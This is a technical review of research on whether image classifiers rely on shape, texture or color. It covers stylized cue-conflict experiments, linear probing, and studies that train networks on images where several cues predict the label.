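# Shape, texture or color: which cue vision networks learn when several predict the label

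## What are visual cues, and how can a test show which one a network uses?

In computer vision, a cue is a property of a pictured object that can indicate its class. Most of the research deals with shape, texture and color. A zebra has roughly the outline of a horse, a striped coat and hardly any color, and each of these properties narrows down what the animal could be. How much a cue helps depends on the alternatives. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* that texture separates a zebra from a horse. Shape, on the other hand, separates a zebra from a car with zebra stripes.

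In ordinary photographs, the cues usually point to the same label. A picture of a zebra shows both the shape and the stripes, so a program that labels zebras correctly may depend on either or both, and its accuracy does not reveal which. The training method does not specify which cue to use either. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, call it "agnostic about what information to consider". Only unusual pictures, such as a pencil sketch with no texture, reveal which cue the program uses, and much of the research consists of making such pictures.

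The literature often uses "feature" both for a property of the object and for something inside the network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) uses "cue" for a property of the object and "feature" for what the network has learned. This distinction is useful because a picture can contain a cue for which the network has no feature.

### The networks and their training images

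An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in a series of layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labeled pictures through the network and slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. A layer's activations are the numbers it passes on for a given picture.

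A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a small neighborhood, so *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes convolution as an inherently local process. The filters cover 3 by 3 positions in the CNN used in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015). Pooling layers between convolutional layers keep only the largest value from each 2 by 2 block, so filters in later layers respond to larger and larger parts of the picture.

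A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into a grid of square patches. One ViT examined in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) divides 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches. Self-attention then updates each patch's activations with a weighted mix of the activations of all patches. Opposite corners of the picture can therefore interact in the first layer, whereas in a CNN they can interact only in later layers.

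Many of these networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose usual training set has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Engineers usually apply data augmentation, which alters each training picture at random while keeping its label. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes the standard random crop as keeping between 8% and 100% of the picture's area. Other augmentations distort the colors, blur the picture or add noise. Such changes can make one cue less reliable than another. For example, a tight crop of a cat's flank shows the fur but not the cat's outline.

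### Shape, texture and color

Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" to mean all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours, including its outline. Local shape consists of the contours and parts visible within a small region, such as a beak or the rim of a wheel. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues illustrate global shape with a square made of small green dots. The figure would still be a square if the dots were red or were elsewhere in the picture, as long as the spatial relations among them stayed the same.

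Texture is a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, such as fur or brickwork. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with bottles: a single bottle is an object, but a picture full of bottles side by side looks much the same everywhere and counts as a texture. Gatys and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. They run a picture through a CNN, take two filters from the same layer, multiply their responses at each position and add up the products:

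$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. The sum runs over all positions, so it records which responses occur together but not where.

Color is the simplest of the three cues to define. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines it as chromatic information independent of layout and texture. Ge and colleagues isolate it by scrambling a picture in a way that destroys its shapes but preserves its color statistics.

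Studies draw the line between texture and local shape in different places. One set of artificial images in Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) uses textures that can be told apart within a square of 10 by 10 pixels. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith use the term more broadly. In one of their datasets, many copies of a small letter form a large letter, and the small letter counts as the "texture", although a letter on its own is a shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define texture as whatever repeats within patches of several sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, however small. Burgert and colleagues also count fine surface detail as texture, so a single scar on an elephant's skin would presumably be texture by their definition and shape by Kim's. Two studies can therefore reach opposite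 conclusions about the same network even if they agree on how it behaves.

### Redundant cues on a grid

Cues are redundant when each one predicts the training label perfectly, so the labels alone cannot determine which cue a network learns. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) create this situation by arranging pictures in a grid. They based the design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of whether a person can shift from one sorting rule to another.

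In an example with three colors and three shapes, the possible combinations form a three-by-three grid. The network trains only on the diagonal: red triangles with label 1, blue circles with label 2 and green squares with label 3. Each cell in the table lists the label predicted by a pure color rule, then the label predicted by a pure shape rule.

| | Triangle | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
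| Red | 1, 1 (training) | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Blue | 2, 1 | 2, 2 (training) | 2, 3 |
| Green | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 (training) |

On the diagonal, color and shape give the same label, so both rules fit every training picture. Any weights that solve either the color task or the shape task on the whole grid also solve the training task. No weights can solve both tasks on the whole grid, because a red circle would need two different labels.

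In the six cells off the diagonal, color and shape predict different labels, so the network's answers there show which rule it follows. For a red circle, the answer 1 matches color, 2 matches shape, and 3 matches neither. To score the network, the researcher computes its accuracy on all nine cells twice, first with the cells labeled by color and then with them labeled by shape. A network that follows color scores 100% on the color labels. On the shape labels it is right only in the three diagonal cells, so it scores 33.3%, the same as random guessing. In general, with L values for each cue, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L on the labels for every other cue.

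Mixed behavior gives scores in between. A network that followed color in four of the off-diagonal cells and shape in the other two would score 7/9 (77.8%) on color and 5/9 (55.6%) on shape. The two scores add up to at most 133.3%, because an answer in an off-diagonal cell can be correct under at most one labeling.

The method also works with more cues. If small size predicted class 3, a shape rule would put a small blue triangle in class 1, a color rule would put it in class 2, and a size rule would put it in class 3.

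### Choice under conflict

Nobody can photograph a cat with the skin of an elephant, so researchers make the picture by stylization, which means repainting one image with the texture statistics of another. The result is a cue-conflict image, whose shape belongs to one class and whose texture belongs to another. The researcher records which of the two classes, if either, the network predicts. ImageNet's classes are much narrower than the categories in these tests, so Hermann, Chen and Kornblith first add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to a category such as "cat".

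The usual summary is the shape bias, a score that became standard through the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and gives 12 shape answers, 48 texture answers and 40 answers that match neither class. Its shape bias is 12/(12 + 48), or 20%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith call a network shape-biased above 50% and texture-biased below it, so this one would be texture-biased. Kim and colleagues object to this measure partly because it excludes answers that match neither class. Two related measures include them in the denominator. Shape match is the share of all conflict images that the network assigns to the shape class, here 12%, and texture match is the share it assigns to the texture class, here 48%.

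Published scores do not always pool the images this way. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) computes a shape bias for each category and reports the median. A shape answer may come from global shape or from a local detail that survived the repainting. In *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming that a network that ignores texture must be using global shape.

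### Decoding a cue from the activations

A network's earlier layers may contain plenty of information about a cue even if that cue has no effect on the network's answer. Baker, Lu and colleagues call this "the latency problem": showing that texture decides a network's classifications does not show that the network failed to capture shape.

A linear probe is the common tool for looking inside. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers, since they take a reading without changing the network. The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs pictures through it and records the activations $h$ at one layer. A small separate classifier then learns to name the cue from those activations alone:

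$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. The decodability of the cue at that layer is the probe's accuracy on pictures it wasn't trained on.

A probe can be trained on different labels from the network's. For example, a researcher could run pictures from all nine cells of the grid through the network that follows color, then train a probe to name the shape from the network's activations. If the probe were right 90% of the time, against a chance level of 33.3%, that would show the activations contain shape information, even though the network's answers don't depend on shape.

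Probes are kept simple because a powerful one might compute the property itself from partial information, or fit noise, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Even a clean result doesn't show that the network uses the property. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

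### Loss of accuracy under suppression

Burgert and colleagues propose a measurement that doesn't require cues to conflict. They weaken one cue in an ordinary picture, change the others as little as possible, and see how much accuracy the network loses. Converting the picture to grayscale removes color. Cutting it into tiles and shuffling them breaks up the shape, and a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges removes much of the texture. If a network's accuracy fell from 90% to 45% on grayscale pictures, it would have kept half of its original accuracy, and one would conclude that it relies heavily on color. None of these changes isolates a cue perfectly. Blurring a coat also softens the contours around it, and some of the loss may come from the picture looking unlike anything in the training set.

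Choice under conflict, decodability and loss under suppression can give different results for the same network. For example, a network might add three points for the class that the texture indicates and two for the class that the shape indicates. On an ordinary photograph of a zebra, "zebra" gets all five points. On a cue-conflict image, the texture class always wins by three points to two, so the shape bias is 0%. Removing the texture from the zebra photograph leaves "zebra" with two points from shape and every other class with none, so the answer stays correct and accuracy does not fall. A probe at the layer where the network adds the points could decode both cues.

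This network's shape bias suggests that it depends only on texture, yet the suppression test shows that it can do without texture entirely. Burgert and colleagues therefore distinguish a network's preference when cues conflict from its reliance on a cue in ordinary pictures. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after deleting information from activations does not prove that the information was unused, because a redundant source may have taken over. The same is true of deleting information from pictures. Here the researcher could remove shape instead and again find no loss, because accuracy would drop only if both cues were removed.

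## What did the stylized cue-conflict experiment find?

Shape bias became a standard score after Geirhos and colleagues posted an experiment in 2018 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. The experiment was meant to decide between two accounts of how CNNs recognize objects. According to the shape hypothesis, early layers detect edges, later layers combine them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. According to the texture hypothesis, the network relies more on an object's texture than on its global shape. The results clearly favored the texture hypothesis. Later studies have questioned the pictures, the score and the explanation, but most start from this experiment.

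### The evidence for each hypothesis

Some support for the shape hypothesis came from looking inside networks. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) keeps one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse until it reaches the pixels. For late layers, the resulting images often show object parts. That fits the shape hypothesis, although a network could detect local shapes such as wheels without registering how they are arranged.

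Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested behavior instead, by showing three CNNs drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named roughly 80% to 90% of the colored drawings correctly, and Baker and colleagues estimated that they got about 40% of the black silhouettes right. Some of the wrong answers were objects with a similar shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee. The study also used nine invented shapes, which people and the networks' upper layers both grouped by whether they were spiky, smooth or cube-like rather than by their proportions.

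Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. In one trial, they gave Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a picture of a silver tuning fork and checked whether its activations were closer to those for a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. The object with the matching shape was closer in 68% of trials on one set of pictures and 97% on another. The strength of this preference for shape varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The test compared shape with color and did not examine texture.

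The evidence for the texture hypothesis showed that networks do well without global shape and badly without texture. Gatys and colleagues summarized each ImageNet picture by the Gram matrix of a late layer, a table of filter products that they use to measure texture. The matrix discards most of the information about where things are in the picture. A linear classifier trained on these matrices still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 87.7% of pictures, compared with 88.6% for the full network, VGG-19.

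Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a CNN that cannot relate distant parts of a picture. Their BagNet scores each small patch separately for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the answer. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top-five accuracy was 87.6%. They also scrambled pictures with the texture method of Gatys and colleagues, which destroys the global shape. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize.

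These results show that local information is nearly enough for ImageNet, but local information includes more than texture. BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks and the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it. Beaks and fingers are local shapes, which neither hypothesis clearly accounts for.

Sketches provided the opposite test because they have shape but almost no texture. *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches* (Ballester and Araujo, 2016) tested both networks on 80 sketches in each of nine categories. "Safety pin" was among AlexNet's ten most likely labels for 79 of the 80 airplanes, and "hook" was among GoogLeNet's for all 80. But both networks had trained mostly on photographs, so they may have failed because line drawings were unlike most of their training images.

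### Silhouettes and edges

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 color pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as airplane, bear, bottle, cat and truck. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They replaced any picture that one of the networks misclassified, so the networks' near-perfect scores on these pictures reflect the selection. They chose 48 texture images, three per category, in the same way. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects often showed many objects of the same kind.

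Converting the object pictures to grayscale made almost no difference to how well people or networks recognized them, but filling the objects in with black did. People recognized 75% of the silhouettes, and the networks recognized between 44% and 54%. On drawings that showed only the edges, people reached 87% and the networks between 18% and 40%. Guessing at random among the 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time, so the networks could still recognize some objects from shape alone.

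The networks' low scores are consistent with the texture hypothesis, but Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that they might have another explanation, since CNNs often fail on pictures whose statistics differ greatly from those of their training images. The scores offer some evidence for this. Edge drawings contain more shape information than silhouettes because they include contours inside the outline. People did better on the edge drawings, but all four networks did worse, and ResNet-50 went from the best of the four on silhouettes to the worst on edges. Missing texture can't explain this, since both kinds of picture lack it. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that looked more like photographs but had the wrong texture for the object shown.

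### How style transfer makes a conflict image

They made these pictures by neural style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) described in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. It combines the content of one picture, such as a cat, with the style of another, such as a close-up of elephant skin. The method compares pictures by running them through VGG-19, and it changes only the pixels of the new picture, not the network's weights.

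The first step is to run the cat through the network and store its activations $P$ at one fairly late layer. If $F$ stands for the new picture's activations at that layer, the content loss measures how far the two are apart:

$$L_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik} - P_{ik}\right)^2$$

The sum compares each filter $i$ at each position $k$, so an ear in the wrong place increases the loss. Matching an early layer would preserve nearly every pixel of the cat, including its fur, whereas matching a late layer preserves the objects and their arrangement but lets the fine detail change.

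The second step is to run the elephant skin through the network and compute Gram matrices at several layers. The entry $G^l_{ij}$ for filters $i$ and $j$ at layer $l$ is the sum of products introduced earlier as a measure of texture.

Suppose a layer has only two filters and four positions. The first filter's responses are 2, 0, 1 and 0, and the second filter's are 3, 0, 1 and 5. Multiplying the two responses at each position and adding the products gives 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 7. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both filters leaves the sum at 7 but would increase the content loss, which is why the method can treat shape and texture separately.

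The style loss compares the new picture's Gram matrices with those of the elephant skin, here called $A$:

$$L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

$N_l$ is the number of filters in the layer, $M_l$ is the number of positions, and $w_l$ is the layer's weight. Gatys and colleagues used five layers, from the first to a very late one, and weighted them equally.

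The third step starts with a picture of random noise. The algorithm works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha L_{\text{content}} + \beta L_{\text{style}},$$

and adjusts all the pixels to reduce it. After many repetitions, the noise has turned into a cat with elephant skin. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets the balance. In one example by Gatys and colleagues, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 produced a field of texture with hardly any trace of the photograph. At 1 to 10, the photograph was easy to recognize but the style matched less well.

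The separation is imperfect, as Gatys and colleagues acknowledge, and usually no picture fully meets both constraints. Each filter in a late layer responds to a sizable region of the picture. A Gram matrix discards the region's location but can still reflect how things are arranged within it, so small pieces of shape can carry over with the texture. Absolute position can carry over too. In their earlier work on texture, Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box from the lower left of a source picture kept reappearing near the same corner of the generated ones, which they traced to filters that respond only along the borders of the picture.

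### Design and results

Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture. They excluded these from the analysis because the cues did not conflict.

In each trial, human observers looked at a small square, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit feedback between later and earlier stages of human vision, because the networks pass information in one direction only. Observers had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the object they saw and to guess if unsure, and that there was no right or wrong answer.

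The study included 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments. In the main conflict test, ten people in their twenties each judged all 1,280 pictures. The table gives the shape bias of these people and of the networks, along with the accuracies from the tests without conflict, all as percentages.

| | Silhouettes | Edges | Textures | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75 | 87 | 90 | 95.9 |
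| AlexNet | 44 | 40 | 100 | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 49 | 28 | 100 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 54 | 18 | 100 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 48 | 24 | 100 | 17.2 |

People almost always chose the shape, while all four networks chose the texture more often than the shape. The networks differed considerably from one another, with AlexNet fairly close to an even split, but the gap between people and networks was far larger.

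In one example from the study, texture completely outweighed shape. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as a tabby with a probability of 71.1%. When the cat was given elephant skin, the three most likely labels became Indian elephant, indri (a lemur) and black swan, the same three in the same order as for the elephant skin by itself.

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue, and many answers in this experiment matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks.

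Two more groups of ten people saw the same pictures with different instructions. One group, told to go by shape, answered almost exactly like the original group. The other, told to ignore shape and go by texture, found this hard and still had a substantial shape bias. The human result therefore doesn't seem to depend on how people interpreted a vague question.

The networks' results depended more on how the pictures were made than people's did. As a check, Geirhos and colleagues filled one object's silhouette with a flat patch of another's texture. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less cleanly than the stylized ones.

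Baker and colleagues had independently run a similar test on VGG-19 with 40 pictures, including a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in 23 cases and a lower one in 17. The shape's label was more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. These results are only loosely comparable with VGG-16's 17.2%, because Baker and colleagues compared the two labels even when the network's top answer was something else, as it usually was. Still, 23 out of 40 is not a strong preference for texture, and the stylized pictures may have made the preference look more general than it is.

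### What the result leaves open

The experiment showed that these CNNs usually classify a stylized picture by texture rather than shape when the two indicate different classes. It is much weaker evidence about how the networks use shape when the cues agree.

The experiment also didn't establish why the networks preferred texture. All four were CNNs trained on ImageNet, so either the architecture or the training data could be responsible. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in a CNN trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs. That makes a peculiarity of ImageNet a less likely cause, but training on photographs in general might have the same effect.

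Nobody had measured how often each cue agrees with the label in ImageNet, so a low shape bias could have two explanations. Texture might predict the label better, for example because a cat's outline changes with every pose while its fur stays much the same. Or the two cues might predict the label equally well, with texture easier for a CNN to extract.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias of CNNs is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They took the success of BagNets as a sign that local textures are enough to do well on ImageNet, and asked, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" They also trained a ResNet-50 on a stylized version of ImageNet, which raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

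The retrained network shows that a ResNet-50 can learn shape, but not that the architecture is neutral between shape and texture. Stylization had given every training picture the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the class and the network had to use other cues. A network with a strong built-in bias toward texture might also have learned shape from these pictures. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to train networks on pictures in which shape and texture predict the label equally well.

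## Which cue does a network learn when shape, texture and color all predict the label?

Several research groups have trained networks on pictures in which two or more cues predict the label equally well. Most of the pictures are simple drawings, because these let researchers pair any shape with any color or texture. In the best-known of these experiments, networks relied on color more than shape, and on shape more than texture. The result for shape and texture is the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found in networks trained on ImageNet, and it depends heavily on how the researchers drew the textures.

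### Decoding after training on matched pairs

Hermann and Lampinen created Trifeature, a set of 100,000 pictures. Each picture shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colors. Each of the 1,000 combinations has 100 versions. The position of the shape varies between versions, and the shape and the texture each have a random tilt of up to 45 degrees.

The researchers assembled training sets of 4,900 pictures from this pool, in which two cues always went together. Some sets linked shape with color and others linked shape with texture. In a set that linked shape with color, for example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, while the textures varied independently. The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets and then used linear probes to decode each cue. They used pictures in which the cues no longer went together for the probes,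 because otherwise a probe could have decoded the shape correctly from the color alone.

When AlexNet was trained on images whose shape and color were linked, probes could decode color from its activations almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. When shape and texture were linked instead, probes could decode shape much better than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order of color, shape, then texture, as does an untrained network.

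Training sometimes removed information about the losing cue. Shape predicted the label perfectly in the sets that linked it with color, yet probes on two of AlexNet's later layers decoded shape less accurately after training than before. Texture also became harder to decode from AlexNet's last convolutional layer after training on sets that linked it with shape. Some information about the losing cue remained, but a network can evidently lose information that would have been enough to solve its task.

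Hermann and Lampinen measured only decodability in this experiment. Color probably decided the answers of the networks trained on linked shape and color, but they did not test this, for example by showing those networks a triangle in the trapezoids' color and recording the predicted label. They also never linked color with texture, so color's advantage over texture is an inference from the other two pairings.

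### Answers to mismatched pictures

Scimeca and colleagues did record the answers, using their grid method. They started with dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures that each show one simple shape on a black background, and gave the shapes four possible colors. Their training sets had four redundant cues (color, size, shape and orientation) with three values each, so the full grid had 81 cells. The networks trained only on the three cells in which all four cues indicated the same label.

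The researchers tested a plain feed-forward network, without convolution or attention, along with a small ResNet and a ViT. They trained each ten times from different starting weights. All three architectures followed color, with accuracies near 100% when the whole grid was labeled by color. The feed-forward network and the ViT scored 33.3%, the chance level, on each of the other cues. The ResNet's answers also depended somewhat on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed color from the redundant cues, size became the leading cue. Shape therefore ranked third of the four cues, although dSprites has no textures.

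The same team repeated the test on UTKFace, a collection of about 33,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values, so the grid had eight cells, and the networks trained on two of them. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as color had in dSprites. The networks classified new faces from the two training cells perfectly. None of the three cues fully accounted for this, so the networks had probably also learned something that the labels did not cover.

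Scimeca and colleagues interpret the reliance on ethnicity as a preference for skin color, which matches the result for colored shapes. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate skin color, because faces with different ethnicity labels may also differ in hair or facial features.

Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) added texture to this kind of test in *DiagViB-6*. Their objects are handwritten digits filled with crops from pictures of tiles, wood, carpet, bricks or lava. Six properties can vary: shape (which digit it is), texture, hue, lightness, size and position. In one experiment, they linked two properties perfectly, with three values each, and let the other four vary at random. They then tested the network only on pictures where the two linked properties were mismatched. A network that follows one of these properties therefore scores 0% when graded on the other,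 rather than the 33.3% it would get on the full grid of combinations.

A ResNet-18 trained with shape and hue linked relied entirely on hue, scoring 0% on shape. When shape and texture were linked, it named the shape of mismatched pictures about as accurately as if texture had never been correlated with the label, and its accuracy on texture was close to zero. It also favored hue, and every other property, over texture. These results rank color above shape and shape above texture, based on the network's answers rather than on probes. The network favored position even over hue. Most of the other networks in the study behaved similarly, although a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet features relied less on position.

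Those networks mostly started from random weights. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) instead used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They invented five categories of objects made of colored patches, which were grouped into segments that formed an overall shape. The shape always indicated the category, and so did one other cue: the color of the whole object, the color of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the location and color of a single patch.

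When shape and the other cue disagreed, the network gave the shape's category no more often than chance in any of the four versions. But it had learned something about shape in three of them, because it did better than chance on pictures in which only shape was informative. The exception was the version in which the whole object's color had also predicted the category, so the network again learned least about shape when the other cue was color.

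### How many exceptions it takes

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on datasets in which one cue always predicted the label and a second matched the label only some of the time. For example, if shape determined the label and color matched it 50% of the time, half of the triangles would be red and the rest would be other colors. They expected probes to decode the second cue more accurately as the match rate rose.

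The decodability of color stayed roughly constant, generally at or below its level in an untrained network, and rose slightly above that level only when color matched the label 90% of the time. Color was about as decodable when it matched the label 70% of the time as when it matched at random.

In the digit pictures, a few exceptions were enough to make the network use shape instead of hue. When Eulig and colleagues let hue disagree with shape in 5% of the training pictures, with the label following shape, the ResNet-18's accuracy on mismatched pictures rose from 0% to 98%. A network that follows hue gets those exceptions wrong, so training keeps adjusting its weights until it uses shape. Accuracy rose less when the label followed texture, from 2% to 39% on average across pairings with each of the other five properties, compared with 62% when no other property was correlated with the label.

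It also helped that the exceptions covered every combination. In another version, the researchers showed the network six of the nine combinations and withheld the other three. Shape accuracy on those three averaged 76% across the five pairings, compared with 99% when exceptions made up 5% of the pictures.

But a few exceptions are not always enough. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, blended textures into CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects in ten classes. The label always matched the object, and each class had its own texture, which matched the label at a rate the researchers controlled. The table shows how a small CNN and a ResNet-18, both trained from scratch, classified images whose object and texture indicated different classes. The figures are percentages averaged over the two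 networks.

| Texture matched the label in training | Answered with the object's class | Answered with the texture's class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (chance) | 30.5 | 6.8 |
| 25 | 24.3 | 29.0 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 55.8 |
| 75 | 8.8 | 74.7 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Even at a match rate of 50%, when half of the training pictures were exceptions, the networks gave the texture's class more than three times as often as the object's. This is probably because the objects were hard to recognize. When the texture carried no information about the label, the networks still named the object correctly in only 30.5% of cases, whereas the ResNet-18 identified the digits almost perfectly. The photographs also kept the objects' natural colors and surfaces, so the added texture competed with those as well as with shape.

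In Malhotra and colleagues' second round of experiments, shape predicted the label in only 80% of the training pictures, while the other cue always predicted it. The ResNet-50 relied almost exclusively on the other cue. Starting from a network trained on Geirhos and colleagues' stylized ImageNet did not prevent this, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last. The shape bias the network had learned on one set of categories did not carry over to new ones.

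The cue a network learns can also depend on the number of training pictures. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colors were a simpler cue than their shapes but usually predicted the answer less well. Their theory implies that a network will use color when data are scarce and switch to shape once the training set is large enough for color's errors to outweigh its simplicity. The trained networks did this. If color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, relying on color would produce no errors on the training set, so by this theory more pictures of the same kind would not cause a switch.

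### How much depends on the drawings

Texture beats shape in some sets of drawings. Park and colleagues also drew handwritten digits whose strokes had a different texture for each class. When the texture had matched the digit in every picture during the main stage of training, a small CNN gave the texture's class for 90.1% of conflict pictures and the digit's class for 3.2%. For a small attention-based network, the figures were 40.1% and 48.0%. Eulig and colleagues had also filled handwritten digits with textures, but in their pictures shape clearly beat texture.

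The two experiments used different networks and different numbers of classes, but the textures probably explain much of the disagreement. Eulig and colleagues' textures were hard to recognize. When only texture predicted the label, the ResNet-18 classified the three textures with 62% accuracy, compared with at least 99% for each of the other five properties. Each texture appeared only within the strokes of a digit and in shades of a single hue, which may not provide enough information to distinguish wood from carpet.

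Park and colleagues used textures that were much easier to learn. In a ten-class version of the digit test, they trained linear classifiers on raw pixels and on the frozen activations of nine networks, two of which had random weights. When texture matched the label perfectly, these classifiers gave the texture's class for an average of 97.5% of the conflict pictures. Texture answers also increased with the match rate when the pictures were in grayscale, so the result did not depend on colors in the patterns. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes a network that similarly favored a low-level pattern over symbols when both were equally present.

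The way textures are added to images can give a network a preference even before training. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, compared a network's activations for an object with its activations for three others, one with the same shape, one with the same color and one with the same texture. When they drew textures directly over the colors, the shape match produced the most similar activations in an untrained CNN. To avoid this initial bias toward shape, they put the textures in a fourth channel, separate from red, green and blue. In the untrained CNN, the most similar activations then came from the color match in 42% of trials, the shape match in 38% and the texture match in 20%.

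They also replaced the pictures with strings of binary digits, 20 for each property. An untrained network then chose shape, color and texture almost equally often, at 35%, 33% and 32%. The earlier preferences came from the way pictures present each property, not from anything about shape itself.

Feinman and Lake measured how much training a CNN needs to learn each cue, though they did not have several cues predict the label at once. When the labels followed shape, the CNN needed 48 pictures, such as six examples in each of eight categories, before it matched unfamiliar objects by shape in at least 70% of trials. When the labels followed color, it needed only six pictures to match by color that often. They point out that a single pixel can reveal an object's color, whereas recognizing its shape requires many.

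This helps to explain why color's lead over shape is more consistent than shape's lead over texture. Color won in Trifeature, in dSprites and in the digit pictures of Eulig and colleagues, and shape had no measurable influence alongside whole-object color in the experiment of Malhotra and colleagues. But color is unusually easy to use in these drawings, because each object has one color or a narrow range of hues, and the colors of different classes are far apart. Closely spaced colors and very distinct shapes might reverse the order, but none of these experiments tested that. Eulig and colleagues chose the values of each property by intuition and say their ranking depends on the dataset.

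In photographs, color is often a much weaker cue. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at a time in ordinary photographs, networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, and almost none when only color did. How much a network relies on color also depends heavily on the classes. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on several collections of color photographs and tested it on grayscale copies. Its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 16.9% on 102 kinds of flowers, but only from 70.3% to 64.1% on a set with ten broad classes.

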